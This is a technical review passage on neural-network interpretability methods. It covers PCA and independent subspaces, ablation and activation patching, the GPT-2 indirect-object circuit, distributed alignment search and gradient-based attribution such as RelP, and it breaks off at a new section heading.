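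*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) rotated the activations of an AlexNet layer at random and counted how many distinct visual concepts the new axes matched. The further it rotated them, the fewer concepts matched. This older result is compatible with the finding about principal components, though it seems to point the other way. Principal components are fitted to the data, so they can do better than AlexNet's neurons even though random directions do worse. Dey and colleagues limit their advice to networks like AlexNet, and Arora and colleagues' results on language models are a reason to keep to that limit.

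Principal components also have to be at right angles to each other, but a network's features may not be. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built 28 stripe detectors with known differences in stripe spacing, stripe angle, and which bands were dark. PCA recovered the spacing and which bands were dark but missed the angle. Independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent and does not require right angles, recovered all three. The researchers judged this by eye from generated images, and they acknowledge the risk of seeing what one expects to see.

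### Splitting the whole space into independent subspaces

Huang and Hahn apply the idea of independence to whole subspaces. They start from the observation that many features exclude one another. If the previous token is "the", it can't also be "a", so a model can pack all possible previous tokens into one small subspace, in superposition, without much interference. The current topic can occur with any previous token, so it needs its own subspace. Each subspace would then work like a variable in a program, holding one value at a time.

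The method finds such subspaces by learning a rotation of the activation space and cutting the rotated coordinates into blocks. Within each block, it finds every activation's nearest neighbour among a large sample of other activations, and it adjusts the rotation to minimise the average distance to that neighbour. In a three-dimensional example, one variable takes values along a few lines in the horizontal plane and another varies vertically. If the horizontal plane is one block, the points in it fall close together on a few lines, whereas the points in a block that mixes the variables scatter over a whole plane and are farther apart.

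The justification comes from information theory. If H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a variable is, then the total dependence among blocks X₁ to Xₛ is

H(X₁) + … + H(Xₛ) − H(X₁, …, Xₛ).

Rotating the activations doesn't change their joint entropy, so lowering the entropy of each block makes the blocks more independent. Distances to nearest neighbours are a rough guide to entropy, so shrinking them within each block should have this effect. If two blocks still share too much information, the method merges them. It needs no labels or hypothesis about what the model is doing. In a toy network that compressed two groups of 20 features into 12 dimensions, it recovered two six-dimensional subspaces, one for each group, almost perfectly.

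The test on GPT-2 Small was harder because earlier researchers had already worked out what information some of its circuits pass along. One circuit completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Huang and Hahn replaced the activity in one subspace at a time with activity from an altered prompt, to see whether the effect was concentrated in a single subspace. When they changed the starting year to one ending in 01, replacing one of the thirteen subspaces, which held less than 4% of the variance, cut the probability of a valid answer by about 30 percentage points. None of the others cut it by more than 5.4.

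The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality, summarises the results of five such tests. It is 0 when every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 when a single subspace has all the effect.

| Way of dividing the space | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Huang and Hahn's subspaces | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse-autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| Principal components, two orderings | 0.38 and 0.32 |
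| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Original axes | 0.21 |

The score of 0.71 somewhat overstates performance, because it comes from the best of 24 settings, chosen on the same five tests. The worst setting scored 0.52, which is still well above principal components but below the clusters of sparse-autoencoder features.

The last experiment tested two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, on prompts that contradict facts the models have stored. A typical prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later asks for the field of his prize. Qwen copies "Literature" from the prompt about 60% of the time, and otherwise tends to answer "Physics" from memory. Huang and Hahn altered the prompt in two ways. In one version they replaced both mentions of Planck with an invented name, so the model could only copy the answer from the prompt. In the other they replaced only the first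 mention, so the model could only answer from memory.

In Qwen, one 256-dimensional subspace affected only recall. Replacing its values with those from the prompt that had nothing to remember made the model copy every time, but using values from the prompt that had nothing to copy didn't make it answer from memory more often. A separate 64-dimensional subspace was crucial for copying. Gemma showed a similar division, whereas principal components and random rotations tended to affect both abilities. Nobody knows the full circuits, so Huang and Hahn say only that the subspaces mediate the two kinds of knowledge, not that they contain them. A subspace might, for instance, carry only the signal that a name has appeared before.

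### Subspaces that overlap

Huang and Hahn require their subspaces to be at right angles, but superposition gives reason to doubt that a model's subspaces always are. When subspaces overlap, ordinary projection counts the shared part twice. For example, the directions u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8) add up to the activation (1.6, 0.8). The ordinary projection of this activation onto u has length 1.6, although u contributed only 1. An oblique projection moves the activation parallel to v until it meets the line through u, which gives the correct length of 1.

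*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) uses oblique projections to divide a prediction among a network's input features. For each feature, the method runs the network on inputs in which only that feature varies and records the activity of the last hidden layer. On an invented formula with known parts, it recovered the parts with a score of 0.989 out of 1, against 0.966 and 0.922 for two established methods. On nine real tabular datasets, however, one of those methods, Integrated Gradients, predicted the effect of removing a feature better on eight and tied on the ninth. The projections' correction for overlap is sound, but so far the practical gain is small. The method also traces predictions to inputs without identifying which internal directions produce a behaviour.

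Their image experiments give another example of variance misleading people. Eigen-CAM, which uses the first principal component to highlight parts of an image, produced the most sharply focused heat maps of the four methods compared, but masking the regions it highlighted reduced the network's confidence the least, on average.

### Identical activity, different causes

No refinement of PCA that uses only activations can solve the problem of the loud neuron. If we swap the two neurons' output weights, the loud neuron now sets the output and the quiet one has no effect. The activations stay the same on every input, and so does everything computed from them, including principal components and independent subspaces. Activations alone are therefore not enough to identify which neuron sets the output.

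Correlating activations with the output doesn't show which neurons produce it either. Suppose a third neuron always has the same activation as the quiet one but has an output weight of 0. It predicts the output perfectly but contributes nothing to it. Gradients distinguish the two neurons because they depend on the weights, but they only measure the effect of small changes to the activations in the dataset. A ReLU neuron that is switched off has a gradient of zero, even if switching it on would greatly change the output.

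The choice of data adds another ambiguity. If plural subjects always appear in longer sentences, PCA may merge grammatical number and sentence length into one direction even if the model uses them separately. When Huang and Hahn collected GPT-2's activations on a different text corpus, with the other settings unchanged, their average score fell from 0.71 to 0.61. More varied text can break up some accidental correlations, but it can't separate the quiet neuron from its copy, because the two match on every possible input. To tell them apart without reading the weights, a researcher has to change one neuron while holding the other fixed.

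## Switching off and swapping neurons and subspaces

Overwriting the quiet neuron's activation changes the output, but overwriting its copy's doesn't. This intervention proves that the output depends on one activation and not on the other, which recordings can't prove. It proves this only for the inputs we tried, the output we measured and the value we wrote in, and the choice of that value matters a great deal.

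### What to write in place of an activation

The simplest method, zero ablation, sets a neuron's value to zero to test what the network would do if the neuron contributed nothing. This is a problem when later layers rely on the neuron's usual value as a constant, as they do with the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B.

Mean ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so it tests whether the model's output depends on the neuron's information about how this input differs from the others. Resample ablation replaces the activation with one from another input, which shows what the model would do if this one part had processed that input instead. Some researchers instead add random noise to the token vectors and use the resulting activations.

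The four-neuron example shows how the answers differ.

| Intervention | Output on A | Output on B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 at zero | −1 | −7 |
| Neuron 3 at its average | 7 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 at zero | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 at its average | 4 | 4 |
| Neuron 2 with its value from the other input | 1 | 7 |

Neuron 3 looks important under zero ablation, but mean ablation shows that it doesn't contribute to the difference between A and B. Swapping neuron 2's activation between A and B swaps the two outputs, so the whole difference passes through that neuron.

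Researchers usually call the swap activation patching when the second input differs from the first in one chosen respect. *Plato’s Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A language model completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". If we replace its internal vector at "Germany" with its vector at "France" from another prompt, the answer becomes "Paris". Across twelve models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, the median success rate for such swaps was 55%. A swap can fail even when the vector encodes the country, for instance because earlier layers have already copied that information to later tokens.

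Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse by giving the model the altered prompt and restoring one activation from the original. This tests whether that part of the model is enough to bring the behaviour back, whereas overwriting tests whether the model needs the part when everything else works normally.

### Scoring a set of neurons over a dataset

To test a set of neurons, a researcher fixes everything else and measures how much of the behaviour remains. Let M be the whole model, C the proposed circuit and C̄ everything outside it. Write m(C, x) for the output measure on input x when only C runs normally and the rest stays at its average, and m(∅, x) for the measure when every part stays at its average. Arora and colleagues then define

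faithfulness(C) = (average of m(C, x) − average of m(∅, x)) / (average of m(M, x) − average of m(∅, x))

completeness(C) = (average of m(C̄, x) − average of m(∅, x)) / (average of m(M, x) − average of m(∅, x)).

All the averages are over the inputs x in the dataset. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behaviour on its own, and a completeness of 0, because none of the behaviour remains when the circuit is switched off. The name "completeness" is a little confusing, since a lower score is better.

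Suppose the four-neuron network should give a high output on A and a low one on B. We could then score it by its output on A and by the negative of its output on B. The sign flips between inputs much as a logit difference changes sign with the correct answer. The whole network scores 7 on A and −1 on B, an average of 3. With every neuron set to its average, the scores are 4 and −4, which average 0. Keeping only neuron 2 also gives an average score of 3, and removing only neuron 2 gives 0. Neuron 2 therefore has a faithfulness of 3/3 = 1 and a completeness of 0/3 = 0.

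Faithfulness can exceed 1. If the parts outside the circuit on balance push the output away from the correct answer, holding them fixed makes the behaviour stronger than in the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70m, a small open model, and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model. Neither circuit is a good account of its model. Lowering the threshold for including a part brought the scores slowly but unsteadily closer to 1.

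### Testing parts together

Suppose a network's output is the larger of two neurons' activations, and both are 5. Setting either one alone to zero leaves the output at 5. A researcher who ablates one neuron at a time will therefore conclude that neither matters, even though setting both to zero reduces the output to 0.

The faithfulness score alone can be misleading here. If we keep the first neuron and ablate the second, the output is still 5, so the first neuron looks like a full explanation. We can find the mistake by checking completeness, because the output is also still 5 when we ablate only the first neuron. We can also find it by setting both neurons to zero and restoring one at a time, since restoring either one brings the output to 5.

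But if the output is the *smaller* of the two activations, restoring one neuron has no effect, while ablating one reduces the output to zero. The effects of the two separate ablations then add up to 10, twice the actual output. So neither restoring nor ablating a single neuron is a reliable test for every network, and the effects of single ablations don't always add up to the effect of a joint one.

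Testing every combination of neurons is impractical. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, which make about 4.7 million pairs, and a network may spread the same information over far more than two neurons. Researchers therefore tend to choose candidates with a method that takes less compute, such as estimating each neuron's effect from gradients, and then ablate the candidates together.

Redundancy of this kind is common in language models. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually keeps recalling a fact correctly until researchers alter many neurons. Most of these neurons have meanings related to the fact, so a researcher can still interpret them, but the model doesn't store the fact in any single one.

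### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to find a complete circuit in a language model. It uses prompts like the one about Mary and John at the store, which ends with "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates and studied which of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads produce the answer. The model scores the correct name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

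For mean ablation, the team averaged each head's output over similar sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice. Every original prompt repeats a name, so averaging over those prompts would have preserved that information. The team also averaged within each template, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

They found the circuit with a method they call path patching. An ordinary swap changes what every later part of the model receives from a head, but path patching changes it only along a chosen route, for example straight to the logits, while other heads keep their original values. They worked backwards from the output, first finding the heads that directly affect the logits, then looking for heads that affect those, and so on.

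The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. In its main steps, some heads detect that "John" has appeared before, and four heads in layers 7 and 8 pass this information to the final position, where it steers attention away from "John". Three "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two other heads make the correct name less likely, possibly to hedge against confident mistakes.

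With everything outside the circuit set to its average, the logit difference was 87% of the full model's, a drop of 0.46. A simpler version of the circuit without some of the heads came within 0.1 of the full model, so it was better by this measure even though it left out heads that the model uses.

The team found one of the omitted groups by accident when they ablated all three name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads took over. In the intact model, four of these heads behave much like name movers, while the rest do different things, such as attending equally to both names. Wang and colleagues suspect that this backup behaviour comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

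Backup heads are a harder problem than two neurons that are both at 5 all along, because some of these heads change what they do once the name movers are ablated. The ablated model then computes the answer in a way that the intact model does not, so the small effect of the ablation doesn't mean that the name movers were unimportant. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions an earlier finding of the same kind, in which normally dormant parts of large language models became active after an ablation and hid its effect.

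Wang and colleagues responded with a stricter version of completeness. Let F be the average logit difference. For every subset K of the circuit, they require

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

to be small, so that the circuit and the model respond alike to the same damage. The score from Arora and colleagues covers only the case where K is the entire circuit. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the team sampled some. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small differences. A greedy search, which built up K one step at a time to make the difference as large as possible, found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. (Such a search is a simple form of adversarial ablation, which looks for the removals that do a hypothesis the most damage.) The circuit is therefore incomplete, as its discoverers acknowledge.

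It also doesn't explain the role of MLP neurons, which the team left running as normal. In early tests, the model still did well when they ablated any one MLP layer except the first. It could no longer do the task when they ablated all the later MLP layers together.

The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating the correct name as well should cause more mistakes. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the correct one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but it provides evidence without ablating any part of the model.

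### How the kind of ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit under other reasonable conditions. Researchers have to decide what replacement value to use, whether to replace a part's whole output or only individual connections, and whether to do so at every token. The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared each made a different combination of these choices.

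The 87% figure depended on these choices. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position also lowered the score. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. In the version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which specifies both connections and token positions, the median was well over 100%. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging also gives a substantially higher number than Wang and colleagues' method of averaging the logit differences and then taking the ratio.

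Scores also varied greatly between prompts, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A ratio can become very large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The circuit matches the model on average, but on many individual prompts its score is too high or too low, and these errors offset each other in the average. This is a serious weakness in a claim about which parts produce a behaviour across a dataset, and reporting the spread as well as the average would reveal it.

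Miller and colleagues argue that no single kind of ablation is the correct one. They studied a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler had written, so its algorithm was known exactly. The model computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries each token's position to an attention head. This information is the same for every input, so resample ablation leaves it intact and the connection looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys it and the connection looks essential. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make errors on this model because they used resample ablation while the answer key was based on zero ablation. With a matching answer key, all three made no errors.

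Both answers are right, because the two kinds of ablation test different things. A circuit for the indirect-object task has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all under zero ablation, but only whatever makes it choose between names under mean ablation over sentences that all call for a name.

### Learning which subspace to swap

Researchers who swap a neuron or a head assume that it corresponds to the feature they are studying. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns the subspace to swap. A researcher first hypothesizes an intermediate step. For example, a network that decides whether two pairs of objects match might first work out whether the objects in the left pair are equal.

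The method rotates a layer's activation vector with a matrix R. It takes two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source. It then rotates the vector back and runs the rest of the network. The hypothesis predicts what the output should be if the intermediate step had come out as it did for the source. Gradient descent adjusts R until the network's outputs match these predictions as often as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed. With k = 1, the method learns a single direction v of length 1, and the swap is

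h_new = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v.

The share of swaps with the predicted result is the interchange accuracy.

In one small example, a network computes whether p and q are both true, coded as 1 for true and 0 for false. It rotates the pair (p, q) by 20 degrees to get its two activations, adds them, and outputs "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8. On (0, 1) the activations are −0.34 and 0.94, so the output is "false". If we replace the first activation with its value on (1, 1), which is 0.60, the sum is 1.54 and the output is still "false". If that neuron carried p, the swap would have changed the output to "true". But if we first undo the rotation, the two coordinates are p and q. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating back gives the same activations as (1, 1), which sum to 1.88, so the output is "true". The network therefore represents p along a direction that combines both neurons.

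Geiger and colleagues tested the hypothesis about matching pairs on small trained networks. In the first layer of one network, they found subspaces for the two equality judgements with an interchange accuracy of 100%, where chance is about 50%. The best groups of whole neurons reached only 60% in a brute-force search. These accuracies are the best of three runs, measured on the training examples. They then checked whether the subspace for the left pair held a judgement of equality or only the identities of the two objects. They could not find the first object's identity in the subspace, which suggests that it held the judgement.

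A second experiment shows why this check is necessary. In BERT, after training on a reasoning task, a 256-dimensional subspace seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", again with an accuracy of 100%. But the subspace split almost perfectly into two parts, each representing the identity of one word. Swapping the whole subspace transferred both words, and therefore also the relation between them. A perfect score therefore doesn't rule out other descriptions of the same subspace, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines more generally whether such explanations are ever unique.

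The researcher also has to choose k, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a variant that learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation.

The method searches for a subspace that works, so it might find one even in a network that has learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues tested this on random, untrained networks. The method could not raise the accuracy above chance in small networks, but the accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The method can therefore exploit random structure if the hidden layer is large enough, so it is sensible to compare results with those from an untrained network of the same size.

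### Can a swap open the path it seems to find?

Makelov and colleagues showed how a search of this kind can go wrong, using a network with three hidden units. Given a number x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × the first + 2 × the second + 1 × the third, which is x. The output comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit also varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second would affect the output if it weren't always 0.

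Suppose we now swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units and leaves out the third. With x = 1 and a source value of 5, the swap changes the units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if x itself had been changed to 5. The swap has this effect because the first unit carries information about x and the second affects the output, but in normal operation nothing passes through this direction to the output.

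Large models have plenty of room for such combinations. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small turns 3,072 activations into a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space, three quarters of the total, do not affect the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the position of the repeated name, which the indirect-object circuit passes along. They searched layer 8's MLP activations, where Wang and colleagues had found no important contribution, and the residual stream just after that layer. They swapped activations along each direction, then repeated the swap without the part of the direction that they estimated could not affect the answer.

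| Swapped part | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream at that point | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |

A fall above 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. The residual-stream direction has about the same effect in all three tests. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the part disconnected from the output, and swapping the whole layer slightly helps the model. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion.

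Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject that label. They argue that such directions reflect how networks represent information. Inputs naturally produce variation in directions that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will usually include some of that variation. In the three-unit network, they calculate that removing the disconnected part of the third unit's direction removes 80% of the swap's effect, although everyone agrees that this unit carries the signal.

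That calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the formula for a swap requires, restores the full effect. But the same is true of the misleading direction, so the test doesn't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions trade roles. The toy network explains how the effect could arise, but evidence that it is an illusion has to come from real models.

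In GPT-2, the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find any structure. They also object to using the logit difference as a measure, because it can halve without changing the answer if the model was almost undecided to begin with. The objection is fair, but GPT-2 was far from undecided. Its odds in favour of the right name were about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall in the logit difference would reduce them to roughly 6 to 1. Several components usually contribute to such a signal, so one component can matter without changing the answer on its own.

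Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment. In it, Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed a fact the model gave, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, but they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so it may only produce one particular answer. Wu and colleagues recommend fitting on many examples and testing on new ones, as Makelov and colleagues had done for the indirect-object task.

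The best evidence for the illusion is a control experiment. Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers and still found such a direction in its activations, and swapping it had an even stronger effect than before. Training can't have built a mechanism out of random weights, so a successful swap in an MLP layer doesn't by itself show that the model uses the subspace. Swapping the whole layer is an additional test that takes little compute, but backup behaviour or cancelling effects could hide the effect of a layer that matters.

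Wu and colleagues also applied the method to the attention heads in layer 8. No single head gave an interchange accuracy above zero for the name's position, and the two heads that Wang and colleagues had identified reached less than 20% together. The layer's combined attention output reached about 48%. Testing heads one at a time would have missed this signal, which is another example of the problem of joint effects.

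### Activations the model never produces

In the three-unit network, the misleading swap set the second unit to 2, although it is 0 on every real input. Zero ablation and added noise also often create activations that never occur naturally, and mean ablation can too. In the four-neuron example, mean ablation would set neuron 2 to 1, but its value is always 2 or 0. Similarly, if a head places singular sentences at one end of a line and plural ones at the other, the average lies in the middle, where there may be no sentences. Resampling gives each part a value it takes on some real input, but there may be no input that produces all these values together.

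Later layers may not respond to such activations as they do to normal ones. A drop in performance may therefore mean that the ablation removed information the model needs, or that it disrupted later layers. A successful swap proves that the network *can* produce the output through the swapped subspace. To show that it normally does, a researcher also needs evidence that activations in that subspace vary across real inputs and that later parts of the network use them.

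The same doubt applies to steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A vector can produce different behaviours at different strengths, so it need not stand for one thing that increases as more of the vector is added. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four tasks, with each of four strengths steering towards only one task. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third.

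Such results are possible because later layers are nonlinear, so adding more of a vector can activate neurons that a smaller amount leaves inactive. Hewitt found the vectors by optimisation, so one could object that they are unnatural and reveal little about the features a model uses. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined "natural" in a way that excludes them. Common alternatives, such as the difference between two average activations, are also odd, and Hewitt thinks they steer less well.

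The experiments prove that such vectors exist, but not that they are typical, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that adding Gemma's direction for grammatical number had the opposite effect to subtracting it, as its label suggests. But steering at one strength can't distinguish that direction from one of Hewitt's, so a claim about what a direction means needs tests at several strengths and in combination with other directions.

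## Estimating every neuron's contribution with gradients

Overwriting one activation and rerunning the model measures the effect of one neuron on one prompt. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total, and each neuron has a separate activation at every token, so a ten-token prompt has about 4.6 million activations to overwrite. Testing each of them individually on 300 such prompts would take nearly 1.4 billion runs, not counting tests of combinations.

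Gradients avoid most of this work. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, works backwards through the layers from the output measure. One backward pass gives the slope of the output measure with respect to every activation in the model.

### Activation times gradient

To estimate what a swap would do, we multiply the slope by the size of the change. If v(x) is a neuron's activation on the original input and v(x′) its activation on an altered input, the estimated contribution to the output measure m is

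(v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v,

with the slope taken at the original input. This method, attribution patching, needs two forward runs and one backward pass, however many neurons the model has. If there is no altered input, we can put zero in place of v(x′). The score is then simply activation times gradient, which estimates the effect of zero ablation.

In the four-neuron example, with A as the original input and B as the altered one, neuron 2 scores (2 − 0) × 3 = 6 and the other neurons score 0. This matches the actual drop in the output from 7 to 1. With zero as the baseline, each neuron's score on A is its contribution to the output, so neurons 3 and 4 lead again.

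Averaging over a dataset can fix this without pairs. Suppose our measure is again the network's output on A and the negative of its output on B. Neuron 3 then scores 8 on A and −8 on B, for an average of 0. Neurons 1 and 4 also average 0, while neuron 2 averages 3. The constant contributions cancel because the dataset is balanced and the measure changes sign with the correct answer.

Averaging can also cancel useful contributions. A neuron that raises the correct answer by two points on half the inputs and lowers it by two points on the other half has the same average score as a neuron that does nothing. Averaging the absolute scores would distinguish the two, but without pairs it would also bring back neurons 1, 3 and 4.

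### When the slope at one point is misleading

A slope describes only the effect of small changes in a neuron's activation, so the estimate can be wrong for a large change, such as setting the neuron to zero. Suppose the output equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 for higher activations. At an activation of 4, the slope is zero, so the estimated contribution is zero, but setting the neuron to zero would lower the output by 1.

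Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point with the average slope between the baseline and the actual activation. In this example, the slope is 1 for the first quarter of that range and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.25. Multiplying it by the change in activation, 4, gives the correct answer of 1. In practice, researchers estimate the average by sampling the slope at a few points, each of which needs its own backward pass. With ten evenly spaced points, only those at activations of 0.4 and 0.8 fall on the rising part, so the average slope is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.8.

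Some versions of the method move the activations directly from one value to the other, while others gradually change the vectors for the input tokens, which changes the activations in turn. Arora and colleagues consider conductance, which is of the second kind, the most principled version, but note that recent benchmarks don't use it.

If two neurons can each compensate for the loss of the other, both may score zero even when each neuron's separate effect is estimated exactly. Ablating neurons one at a time has the same limitation.

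### RelP: changing the backward pass

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared attribution patching with real swaps on 100 prompts from the indirect-object task. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the two was 0.006, so the fast estimate was useless there. Their own method, RelP, reached 0.956 with the same number of passes. (They scored each block's whole output at each token, so the test doesn't show how accurate the scores are for single neurons.)

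RelP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining image classifiers and other networks. It leaves the forward pass unchanged but treats parts of the nonlinear steps as constants in the backward pass.

| Step | What it computes | Change in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | A vector divided by a measure of its size | Hold the divisor constant |
| SiLU (another name for Swish) | z × σ(z), where σ rises from 0 to 1 | Hold σ(z) constant |
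| Attention | A weighted sum of vectors from different tokens | Hold the weights constant |
| Gated product | One number times another | Halve the gradient |

SiLU, for example, reaches its lowest point at z = −1.28. Its slope there is zero, so ordinary activation times gradient gives a contribution of zero, even though the output is −0.28. Holding σ(z) constant at 0.22 gives the correct contribution, −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28.

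Normalisation causes a similar problem. Doubling a vector leaves its normalised version unchanged, so the contributions of its entries, computed with ordinary gradients, add up to zero. Holding the divisor constant makes these contributions add up to the output instead.

The half rule corrects double counting. Suppose a gated neuron multiplies an input by itself, so an input of 3 gives 9. The slope at 3 is 6, so multiplying the input by the slope gives 18, twice the real output. The same happens in any gated neuron when σ is held constant, because doubling the incoming vector multiplies the product by four. Arora and colleagues prove that, with these rules, the contributions add up to the same total at every layer.

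Contributions can add up to the correct total even when some of them are wrong. Holding the attention weights constant leaves out any effect a part has by changing where later heads attend. Several heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit work this way, steering later attention away from the repeated name. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report smaller gains for attention outputs than for MLP outputs and the residual stream, and suggest that attention needs better rules.

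RelP can also miss inhibition. If one neuron keeps a later neuron switched off, σ is near zero at the later neuron and almost no gradient passes back through it. RelP therefore gives the first neuron little credit, although removing it could switch the later neuron on and change the output.

### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Neurons had looked like a poor basis for circuits in earlier comparisons with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. In Pythia-70m, about 100 of these features explained most of the model's subject-verb agreement, whereas it took roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues reproduced this result.

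Arora and colleagues attribute the gap largely to what earlier researchers had counted as a neuron and how they had scored it. Earlier work had treated the coordinates of an MLP block's output as neurons. The block produces that output by adding up its neurons' contributions, a step called the down projection, so the coordinates are those of the residual stream, whose axes have no special meaning. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the down projection.

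Their main test used Llama 3.1 8B and the sentence pairs for subject-verb agreement. They averaged each neuron's score over the 300 training pairs, kept the highest-scoring neurons, set the rest to their average values, and tested the resulting circuit on the held-out pairs. They treated the same neuron at two token positions as separate parts. When they computed the scores with integrated gradients, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of output coordinates. The difference was about the same in Gemma 2 2B.

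With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits in Llama were still somewhat larger than those made of sparse-autoencoder features. RelP closed this gap, with about 200 neurons (roughly 0.04% of the neurons at a single token) giving near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP also needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients when Arora and colleagues provided only the original sentences and used zero as the baseline. This setting matters because ordinary text rarely comes in matched pairs.

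RelP's advantage was less clear on a separate benchmark that scores whole attention heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1. The benchmark measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower scores are better. RelP averaged 0.08 over five tasks, the same as a version of plain attribution patching, while random choices averaged 0.74. The special rules may matter more for individual neurons than for whole blocks, at least in this model.

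In a 500-neuron circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", the high-scoring neurons at "secretaries" are mostly in the middle layers and tend to track whether the noun is plural. For example, neuron 4140 in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", just before the verb, the high-scoring neurons are mostly in the last layers and track the form of the verb. The highest-scoring neuron in the circuit is harder to summarise. It has positive activations on the English word "it" and negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns. A few neurons have negative scores, which means that on average they push the model towards the wrong verb.

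These results also raise doubts about an earlier comparison between learned features and neurons. According to Arora and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work compared learned features only with neurons selected by an activation threshold. This is a weak baseline because firing strength is a poor guide to influence, so the comparison can't show how much better learned features are than neurons chosen by attribution.

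A list of neurons also leaves out how they work together. To find the connections, Arora and colleagues repeated the calculation with a later neuron as the target instead of the output. They multiplied the earlier neuron's activation by the slope of the later neuron's activation with respect to it, which gives the amount of the later activation that the earlier neuron supplies. If the earlier neuron supplies 1 out of a total activation of 4, and the later neuron contributes 2 points to the logit difference, the connection accounts for a quarter of those points, or 0.5. To count only direct influence, they blocked gradients from passing through the MLP layers in between.

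They started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 connections between them on each example. Keeping about 100,000 connections preserved over 80% of the behaviour, but a diagram with that many connections is too large to read. Their method of scoring connections did better than two alternatives.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

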